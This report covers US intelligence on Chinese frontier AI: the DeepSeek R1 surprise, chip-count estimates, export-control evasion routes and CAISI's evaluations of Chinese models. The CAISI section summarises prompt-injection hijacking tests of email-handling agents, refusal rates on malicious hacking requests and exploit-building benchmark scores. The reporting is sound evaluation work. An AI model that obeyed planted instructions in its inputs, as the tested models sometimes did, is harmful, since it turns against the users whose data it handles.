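# Government Intelligence on Chinese Frontier AI and Technology Transfer

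## What governments want to know about Chinese AI, and who finds out

Governments, above all the US government, gather intelligence on Chinese frontier AI to learn how capable China's most advanced AI is, what its developers used to build it, and how much it depends on foreign technology. A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Most of this work is scientific and technical intelligence, which studies other countries' research, engineering and weapons. Some is counterintelligence, which detects and stops foreign spying, because some of what Chinese developers use may have left American companies without permission.

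In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". Oliver Guest, a researcher at the AI policy think tank IAPS, called this monitoring critical. He cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose success surprised many policymakers even though some public sources had discussed its importance months earlier. At least in that case, officials seem to have been surprised more because they overlooked public information than because they lacked secret intelligence.

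### The questions

Officials first want to know how capable the models are, since the other questions matter much less if the models are poor. They ask which tasks the best Chinese models can do, how many months these models trail the best American ones (if they trail at all), and whether they could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Developers publish test scores with each release, but they choose the tests themselves.

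Then come the ingredients: data, training methods, skilled people, and compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Compute is the easiest of these to count, and a rule of thumb ties it to figures that developers often publish. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a fragment of a word) in the training text:

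operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10,000 such chips would need a little over 17 days. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the analyst counts only those. An analyst can use this calculation to check whether a developer's account of its own training is internally consistent. But the calculation leaves out failed runs and experiments before the final run, and it doesn't show where the chips or the text came from.

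A released model is also somewhat out of date, because its developer finished training it weeks or months earlier and may already have a stronger one in-house. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists predicting what unreleased models can do among the tasks of a dedicated government team. The team would work from research, code, indirect signals or the models' weights (their trained parameters). IFP adds that this requires people who have worked on frontier-scale models themselves.

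Chinese AI developers may not know how the Chinese state and army use their models. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. A military institute can adapt one without telling the company that made it, so anyone who wants to know about military use has to study the users.

What policy can achieve depends largely on the last question, what came from abroad. Better enforcement can slow the successor to a Chinese model that depends on smuggled American chips, but it will do little if the model depends on ideas that its makers worked out themselves or read in published papers. Most models probably depend on some of each, and people disagree about the proportions.

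### Ways of collecting

Western agencies developed this kind of intelligence largely by tracking weapons. A missile programme needs factories, a test range, and flights that radars and infrared satellites can follow. In The War Zone's *Can U.S. Intel Keep Up With China’s Tsunami Of Weapons Developments?*, Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said that warships are hard to hide because China builds them in only a few places, while missiles and other high-technology systems are smaller and easier to conceal. Heath thought American agencies could gather considerable data on systems China had deployed, but had much more trouble with those still in development. A weapon's appearance can also be misleading. Robert Peters, a researcher on strategic deterrence, mentioned a Chinese bomber that closely resembles the American B-2 stealth bomber but, according to the US Air Force,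 has no stealth characteristics.

Chinese AI developers publish far more than missile designers do, including papers, code and often model weights. But the most valuable parts of their work are much harder to observe because they have almost no physical form. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A new training idea may take only a page to describe. Satellites cannot photograph either one, and a successful training run produces no visible event comparable to a missile test flight.

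Governments therefore rely more on open-source intelligence for AI than they do for missiles. The term means intelligence drawn from public or commercially available material, and is unrelated to open-source software. Technical reports describe how a model works and sometimes how long it took to train. Job advertisements show what a company is trying to build, and tender notices from army units show what they want to buy. The weakness of this material is that its authors choose what to publish. A company under export controls has a strong reason to describe the chips it may lawfully own and leave out any others.

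Testing a Chinese model is the closest equivalent to examining a captured aircraft. If the model's weights are open, testers can run it on their own machines, unobserved, for as long as they like, and can retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards. If the developer keeps the weights and sells online access, testers see only the model's answers, and the developer may notice the testing. Either way, testers learn what the model can do, but little about how it was developed and nothing certain about the next one.

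Satellite imagery is good for spotting data centres, which are large and use a lot of power. David Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, put the draw of a major AI campus at 300 megawatts, 500 megawatts or, increasingly, a gigawatt or more. Substations and cooling plant on that scale are easy to see from above, and their capacity limits how many chips the site can run. If each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a 300-megawatt site can run at most 200,000 chips. Imagery does not show whether the halls are full, whose chips are in them, or whether those chips are training a frontier model or recommending videos. It also misses compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

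Investigators can trace the chips themselves through customs declarations, shipping documents, company registers and bank transfers. These records can link a seller to a buyer and show when the buyer is a month-old firm with no engineers. Each resale makes the chips harder to trace. According to Feith, restricted chips and servers can pass through distributors, shell companies, freight forwarders and ports in Southeast Asia, so investigators who know the first recipient may still know very little about the last.

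To learn about intentions and unreleased models, agencies mostly need secret information. Intercepted messages might contain a laboratory's internal test results or its managers' complaints about chip supply, and intruders in its network might even copy a model's weights. Encryption and the volume of traffic make such messages harder to collect and analyze. A human agent can explain what a document leaves out, such as which approach failed, who quarrelled, or what the ministry asked for. But case officers take years to recruit such people, and an agent without technical training may misreport important details. Secret findings are also the hardest to share, because anyone who reads them may be able to work out the sources and methods (the people and techniques) that produced them.

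### How technology crosses the border

Technology transfer is the movement of know-how, hardware or software from one country to another, and much of it is legal. A Chinese company can buy any chip not covered by export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods and technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. It can also invest in a foreign start-up, hire an engineer who trained in California, join a research project with a foreign university, or read what American laboratories publish. Governments try to limit some of this activity by screening investments and vetting visa applicants, but they are not always satisfied with the results. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an audit of how well the intelligence agencies support the vetting of Chinese applicants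 for student and research visas.

Other channels are plainly illegal. Diversion sends controlled goods to a forbidden buyer through a permitted one. Employees copy confidential files for a new venture, or hackers steal them from outside. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to classify. Developers routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model through false accounts usually breaks the competitor's terms of use, whether or not it breaks a law.

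On compute, Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, said Washington should close five routes around American controls: buying, renting, smuggling, stealing and building. Renting differs from the others because nothing crosses a border. A company that may not import a chip can use thousands of identical ones in a data centre overseas. Feith used "building" to mean buying the machines, servicing and know-how with which China could make its own advanced chips. The testimony argues for tighter controls, and it is better evidence that these routes exist than of how much China obtains through each.

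Feith also said that Washington has no systematic way of noticing when an obscure start-up becomes strategically important, a problem that comes before collection. That change can happen in six months. Officials often find out because the company wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion. Meanwhile, he said, Chinese buyers, recruiters and spies are searching for such firms.

### Who does what in the United States

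Seven American bodies do most of the work on these questions. Some belong to the intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates.

| Body | Part in the work on Chinese AI | In the intelligence community? |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Recruits human agents abroad; writes analysis from all kinds of sources | Yes |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications; its AI Security Center protects AI systems from foreign threats | Yes |
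| Defense Intelligence Agency | Studies foreign armed forces and their weapons, including military uses of AI | Yes |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates espionage and trade-secret theft inside the United States | Yes, for its intelligence work |
| Energy Department | Draws on the scientists of its national laboratories for technical judgement | Its intelligence office only |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Runs export controls and keeps the Entity List of restricted foreign organisations | No |
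| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models | No |

The National Reconnaissance Office buys most of the government's commercial satellite imagery, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sets the requirements for that imagery and analyses it. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the two agencies have not aligned their efforts well.

Much of the policy on Chinese AI runs through BIS and CAISI, which are both parts of the Commerce Department and outside the intelligence community. BIS has to decide whether a buyer in a third country is honest, which depends on secret information. The Senate committee wrote that it knew of no formal mechanism for giving the President and Congress a full national security assessment before a major AI export. CAISI, by contrast, can work on models that anyone can obtain, so it has few sources to protect. The House Science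 Committee (2026) described it in a January 2026 hearing charter as testing the most advanced American and foreign models, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate.

The NSA's role is growing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explained that an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the agency decide which advanced systems count as a "covered frontier model" and set up a voluntary review of them before release to find and repair flaws. The review may also give the NSA an early look at American models, which it could then compare with Chinese ones.

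Defensive work draws stronger complaints. At a House hearing on 21 July 2026, the former national security adviser H.R. McMaster said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because the campaign against terrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. But Defense One noted that AI still lacked a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one the White House had ordered for quantum technology. The Energy Department's laboratories are also partnering with frontier AI companies, and CSIS's *A Security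 Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* argued that these close ties help defence research but make any theft more damaging.

Weapons intelligence is better established than intelligence on Chinese AI. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute told The War Zone that the United States has several agencies with deep expertise on weapons systems, and he doubted that China's new hardware had overwhelmed them. By contrast, none of the seven bodies in the table works only on Chinese AI.

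### The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2027

Each year Congress tries to pass an Intelligence Authorization Act, which gives the intelligence agencies legal powers, requires reports from them and authorises their spending. Separate appropriations acts provide the money. The Senate's version for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, is S. 4615. Most of its figures are in a classified schedule. The public text of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives few figures besides $568 million for the Director of National Intelligence's management account and $514 million for CIA pensions. By comparison, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the whole National Intelligence Program.

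The committee voted 14–3 on 20 May 2026 to send the bill to the full Senate, with Democrats Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff voting against. Much of the bill is reorganisation. It would trim the Director's office and limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. One title deals with AI, and its eleven sections range from labelling AI outputs in lethal targeting to a pilot scheme for sharing threat information with AI developers.

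Two other changes in the bill would directly affect technology transfer. The Director would have to analyse the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology, which in the committee's report includes model weights, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Taken literally, this would impose a three-month wait on every such licence. The bill would also count any enterprise domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as a "foreign instrumentality" under the law on economic espionage. Prosecutors would then no longer need to show that a foreign government owns or directs the company that gained from a theft. The bill would also create counterintelligence offices at the Treasury and Commerce departments.

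The House has its own version, H.R. 9624, which Legis1 dates to 9 July 2026. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved the bill on 20 July and said it would, among other things, give the NSA's AI Security Center a firmer legal basis and a larger role, and improve the collection and sharing of open-source intelligence.

Congress often passes intelligence acts as part of the much larger annual defence bill. The 2026 act was Division F of that bill, and the two intelligence committees had negotiated its wording, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The 2027 defence bill has had more difficulty passing. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House approved its version on 22 July 2026 by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of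 the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason.

On 8 December 2026 the House Armed Services Committee released a final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose Division F is again the Intelligence Authorization Act. Neither chamber had yet passed that text, so S. 4615 was not law at that date. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House Rules Committee would take up the 4,110-page bill the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a stopgap to keep the government funded. If the two committees negotiated Division F as they did the year before, it is a compromise between the Senate and House versions and may omit provisions of S. 4615.

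## The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that nearly matched o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had introduced a few months before. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, which TechSpot called a one-day record. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train such a model for a few million dollars, AI companies might need far fewer chips. American officials and AI developers said R1 had surprised them too, although DeepSeek had published most of the underlying work over the previous year.

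### What was public before R1

DeepSeek began as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (May 2023), a profile in the Chinese business press, described the fund's supercomputer, which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It also quoted the founder, Liang Wenfeng, on the fund's plan to build large language models.

Technical evidence followed a year later with DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks and so does far less arithmetic than its size suggests. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) ranks it as the strongest open-weight mixture-of-experts model at the time. V2 also needed much less memory to process long texts. DeepSeek cut its prices so sharply that year that it started a price war with larger Chinese rivals (Fortune, 2025).

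On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online, about ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. In late December, DeepSeek released V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) disclosed that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model from its R1 series. A careful reader could therefore have known, almost four weeks before R1's release, that DeepSeek already had a stronger reasoning model in-house.

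DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further through trial and error. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each problem in mathematics or programming, and software checked which were correct. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. During this process, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a mathematics competition for American school students. According to *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, o1 beat R1 on six of the eleven tests for which DeepSeek had listed both scores. R1 cost much less to use, at $2.19 per million tokens of output compared with $60 for o1, according to S&P Global.

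### Who was surprised

Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, gave the most specific account at a conference in June 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that her team had met senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Energy Department, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, within that range, but OpenAI had not expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese. Mulligan said this was jarring for the government as well.

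*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations also said they were surprised. It argues that the missed warning signs were visible to anyone who knew where to look. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek since 2023 and reported the size of its new office, about 21,000 square feet. Its home city, Hangzhou, runs China's largest scheme for subsidising AI developers' compute, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year.

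These are weak signs, because many Chinese start-ups had large offices, flattering press and local subsidies, and most did not go on to match OpenAI. V2, the November preview and the V3 report are much better evidence, and specialists had noticed the company's work. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that its analysts had been discussing DeepSeek for months and that the American public had not cared. Epoch AI also found that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024.

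### Checking the training figures

Much of the shock came from the reported cost of under $6 million, and many people suspected that DeepSeek was hiding something. The V3 report contained enough figures to test this with the rule of thumb for training compute, counting only the parameters the model uses on each token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main phase, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so this comes to about 9.6 billion chip-seconds:

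3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

Each chip therefore averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Gregory Allen, an AI policy researcher at CSIS, testified to the House Science Committee that the American controls of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia kept the H100's processing power in the H800 but slowed the links.

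DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The version of the H800 built for large servers can do at most about 1,980 trillion such operations a second, so DeepSeek's chips ran at roughly 17 per cent of their maximum speed. Epoch AI estimated 23 per cent because it assumed a slower version that plugs into an ordinary computer slot. DeepSeek's later hardware paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), identifies the server version, so 17 per cent is the better figure.

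That is low, but there are good reasons for it. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips must constantly send each other data because the sub-networks that handle a token sit on different chips. The links inside an H800 server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 in an H100 server. Epoch AI calculated that sending one part of this traffic entirely over the slower network between servers would have taken more than 11 days, and that sending all the traffic could have taken longer than the entire training run. DeepSeek avoided this by keeping more of the traffic inside each server and sending data while the chips were calculating. It also did some steps at higher precision, which is slower.

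The reported training time is also consistent with the reported chip-hours. DeepSeek said that training on each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, or about 55 days for the full 14.8 trillion. Dividing the chip-hours by the number of chips gives 54 days. A claim of only 400,000 chip-hours would have been impossible, because each chip would have had to run faster than its maximum speed. Epoch AI thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

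But the calculation tests only the ratio of tokens to chip-hours. If DeepSeek had used twice as many of both as it reported, the speed per chip would be the same. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters from the released model, but they cannot count the tokens. Epoch AI believes the token count because 14.8 trillion is normal for a model of this size, and because better design explains how V3 could outperform Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the compute. These reasons make DeepSeek's account plausible but don't prove it.

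DeepSeek's cost figure covers less than many readers assumed. According to The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, DeepSeek counted about 2.79 million chip-hours, including 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for final tuning, and multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.58 million. The V3 report excludes earlier research and experiments, so the figure leaves out failed runs as well as salaries and the price of the chips. Allen said it was therefore unfair to compare it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies spend on developing a model.

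Cunningham (2026) estimated in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a large training programme's compute. That estimate concerned newer models, but if it also held for V3, the whole programme would have taken at least 13 million chip-hours, or about nine months on the same 2,048 chips.

The first version of the R1 paper gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left it out because it would have revealed a larger stock of chips. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training had cost about $1 million. A later version of the paper reported 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000, with the main training on 512 chips. Epoch AI had assumed, from DeepSeek's earlier work, that the model wrote about 65,000 answers for each training step, but the actual number was 512. Its cost estimate was only about three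 times too high, so another assumption must have lowered the estimate, probably the one about chip efficiency. The later figures cover only the successful runs, so they do not show whether Patel and colleagues were right.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

Sources largely agree on the oldest part of the stock, about 10,000 A100s. NSDPI (2025), a national security institute at the University of Virginia, dated the purchase to 2020, and Patel and colleagues dated it to 2021. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cited a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 by mid-2022. All of these dates put the purchase before the first American controls on such chips.

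Estimates of the number of newer chips vary widely. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, an account of a private discussion in China, gives a low one, and Patel and colleagues give a much higher one. The highest is in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the press release in which the House Select Committee on China announced its investigative report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). Another figure comes from leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, which Zhang (2026) described for the Chinese outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. "Hopper" in the table is Nvidia's name for the chip generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a much weaker model for the Chinese market.

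| Source | Estimate | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitechs, early 2025 | About 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s | Public information, and a belief that DeepSeek obeys export rules |
| Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | About 50,000 Hopper chips, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, besides the 10,000 A100s | SemiAnalysis's own research and its commercial model of the chip market |
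| House Select Committee on China, April 2025 | More than 60,000 Nvidia chips | Outside reporting |
| Zhang, July 2026 | The equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months | Minutes of the founder's remarks to investors, which DeepSeek had not confirmed |

The committee's figure is probably not independent of SemiAnalysis's, because 50,000 Hopper chips and 10,000 A100s add up to 60,000. The committee was also cautious, saying that DeepSeek "reportedly" used the chips and that they "may" have reached it in breach of export controls. *DeepSeek Unmasked* referred to tens of thousands of chips that were "currently" restricted, but many of these would have been legal when DeepSeek bought them. Patel and colleagues attributed the size of the stock mainly to the slowness of the controls. The 10,000 H100s are harder to explain, since Nvidia designed the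 H800 because it could no longer ship the H100 to China.

Raw chip counts also exaggerate the disagreement. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100, and an H20 about a seventh. If the remaining 30,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate were H20s, the whole stock would equal about 28,000 H100s. The minutes still imply much less. If most of the 20,000 had arrived in the previous two months, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before that, more than a year after R1.

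Several explanations could reconcile these numbers. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer and still had many H20s on order, and some of those may never have arrived. A founder asking investors for money to buy compute also has a reason to make it sound scarce. Or the minutes may be unreliable. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) dated the meeting to May 2026 and the leak to 23 July. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. But its sources said that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated over the leak, which suggests the remarks were not entirely invented.

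DeepSeek wrote in its hardware paper that the network it built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that it deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". These figures describe one cluster, and the company may have had others.

### Was it an intelligence failure?

Intelligence warning can fail because an agency never collected the relevant information, misjudged what it had collected, or had its analysts ignored by policymakers. In DeepSeek's case, the public evidence points mostly to misjudgement.

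Anyone could try DeepSeek's November preview and read the V3 report, so collection was not the main problem in assessing the company's abilities. Agencies would have needed secret or commercial records to count DeepSeek's chips, but a better count would not have shown how good R1 was.

Nvidia, an American company, also had some relevant knowledge. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that, according to Nvidia's own records, Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. Nvidia staff had also reported internally that V3 needed only 2.788 million chip-hours. At the time DeepSeek was on no American blacklist, and Nvidia treated it as an ordinary customer. The letter does not date the internal report, and the figure also appears in the published V3 report. The letter therefore shows that Nvidia staff knew DeepSeek's work well,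 but not that they knew the result before everyone else.

The Cipher Brief argues that there was a failure of analysis, since DeepSeek surprised senior officials even though some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024, a few months before. It infers that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. That is possible, but a few employees trying a chatbot is not an assessment. The officials may also have been surprised because nobody senior had read a good assessment, which, if one exists, is probably still classified.

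Mulligan's account is better evidence because it shows what some officials had heard. OpenAI, which had every reason to follow its rivals closely, had given them an accurate estimate of its lead. But OpenAI, and apparently the officials too, had not considered that the nearest rival might be Chinese. Industry and government seem to have shared this analytical mistake. Outside specialists such as those at SemiAnalysis are a better example of people who were not heard. They had written about DeepSeek for months but had no official role in warning anyone.

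Analysts would also have had little time to give a warning. The preview came out two months before R1, and the V3 report less than four weeks before, over Christmas and during a presidential transition. R1 was released on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. From late November, an analyst could reasonably have warned that a Chinese company might match OpenAI's reasoning models within months. Predicting the fall in Nvidia's shares would have been much harder, because investors had barely reacted to the V3 report's cost figure in the month since its publication.

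### The lessons people drew

The Cipher Brief recommends that the intelligence agencies give foreign technology much more attention, even when it has no direct military use. It proposes turning a small office under the Director of National Intelligence into a centre with authority to write its own analysis and plan collection. It also calls for yearly assessments of important technologies, more staff with security clearances at BIS, and looser rules for talking to American companies. Agencies treat such contact as "foreign intelligence collection", and officers must go through a lot of bureaucracy first.

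Of the proposals, easier contact with companies best fits the timeline. Nvidia's engineers could have explained how DeepSeek got so much out of its chips, and independent analysts could have explained what the $6 million covered. But officials did talk to OpenAI, and they came away with its estimate and the same gap in knowledge. They would also have needed to hear from people who followed Chinese developers.

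Yearly assessments would have been too slow, because DeepSeek went from V2 to R1 in about eight months. More secret collection might have settled the argument over chips, but it would have revealed less about capability, since that evidence was already public.

*DeepSeek Unmasked* recommended that the government prepare for strategic surprise in advanced AI. It quoted an unnamed American AI executive who thought the US lead was closer to three months than to the 18 that some in the industry claimed. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises Congress on China's economy and security, said at an event in May 2025 that Americans should always assume China's best AI "is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). That assumption would have been correct for DeepSeek in December 2024, when it had an unreleased version of R1. But it applies equally to every Chinese developer,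 so it could not have helped officials decide which company to watch. Someone with the right training could have identified DeepSeek by reading the V3 report closely that month, but The Cipher Brief's proposals say little about hiring such people.

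## US government tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, eight months after R1 came out, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI has since tested several more Chinese models, and in July 2026 it published results for one a week after the model was released.

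### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, describes the method in detail. GLM-5.2 comes from Zhipu AI, a Beijing company founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, which trades abroad as Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Zhipu's online service, so Zhipu could not see the questions. It used a compressed version of the model because Zhipu seems to serve that version to its customers. To check its set-up, CAISI repeated two tests for which Zhipu had published scores, and it reproduced Zhipu's results.

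For comparison, CAISI chose recent American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at breaking into software. CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the American models without the filters that normally block risky requests, because a refusal would count as a failure. The public cannot get those versions, so the scores compare what the models can do, which may differ from what a hacker could get out of each.

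The tests are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The table gives percentage scores for seven of the nine benchmarks that CAISI reported.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
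| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in public software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

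All five models score so close to full marks on the science and mathematics questions that the differences mean little. Their scores differ meaningfully on long practical tasks in software and hacking, where the model works as an agent, running commands and choosing its next step based on the results.

CAISI also tests security. In a hijacking test, an agent handles someone's email, calendar and documents, and one of those items contains instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models.

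GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that simply asked it to build an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI notes that these figures are a lower bound on how much the model would help with misuse, since retraining can remove the refusals altogether.

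### Results since 2025

The 2025 evaluation was broader than the later ones. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them, by the widest margins in software engineering and hacking. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey a hijacker's instructions. To measure censorship, CAISI asked the models about politically sensitive subjects. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

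CAISI also compared costs and found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek charged little per token, but a model that needs more tokens or more attempts to finish a task can still cost more overall. The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 has no section on cost or censorship.

In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro took that position the following spring. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and judged it to be about eight months behind the best American models. GLM-5.2 followed in June, and CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at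 its release.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. CAISI tested it jointly with UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and they published their findings on 23 July, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

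The two institutes also tested K3 in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulation was easier than a real network in some ways, since nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had made sure the attack was possible. The institutes also warned that K3's overall cyber score was less certain than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

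GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in this assessment, compared with 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own July report. The institutes do not explain the difference, which probably comes from how the tests were set up. The difference is about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

### From scores to months

Benchmark percentages mean little to a minister or a member of Congress, so testers often convert them into a time lag. They find the first American model that reached the Chinese model's score and subtract its release date from the Chinese model's.

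To do this for overall ability, CAISI has to combine many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to score people who sit different exams. Every model gets an ability and every task a difficulty, and a statistical fit chooses the values that best explain who solved what. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, this amounts to:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

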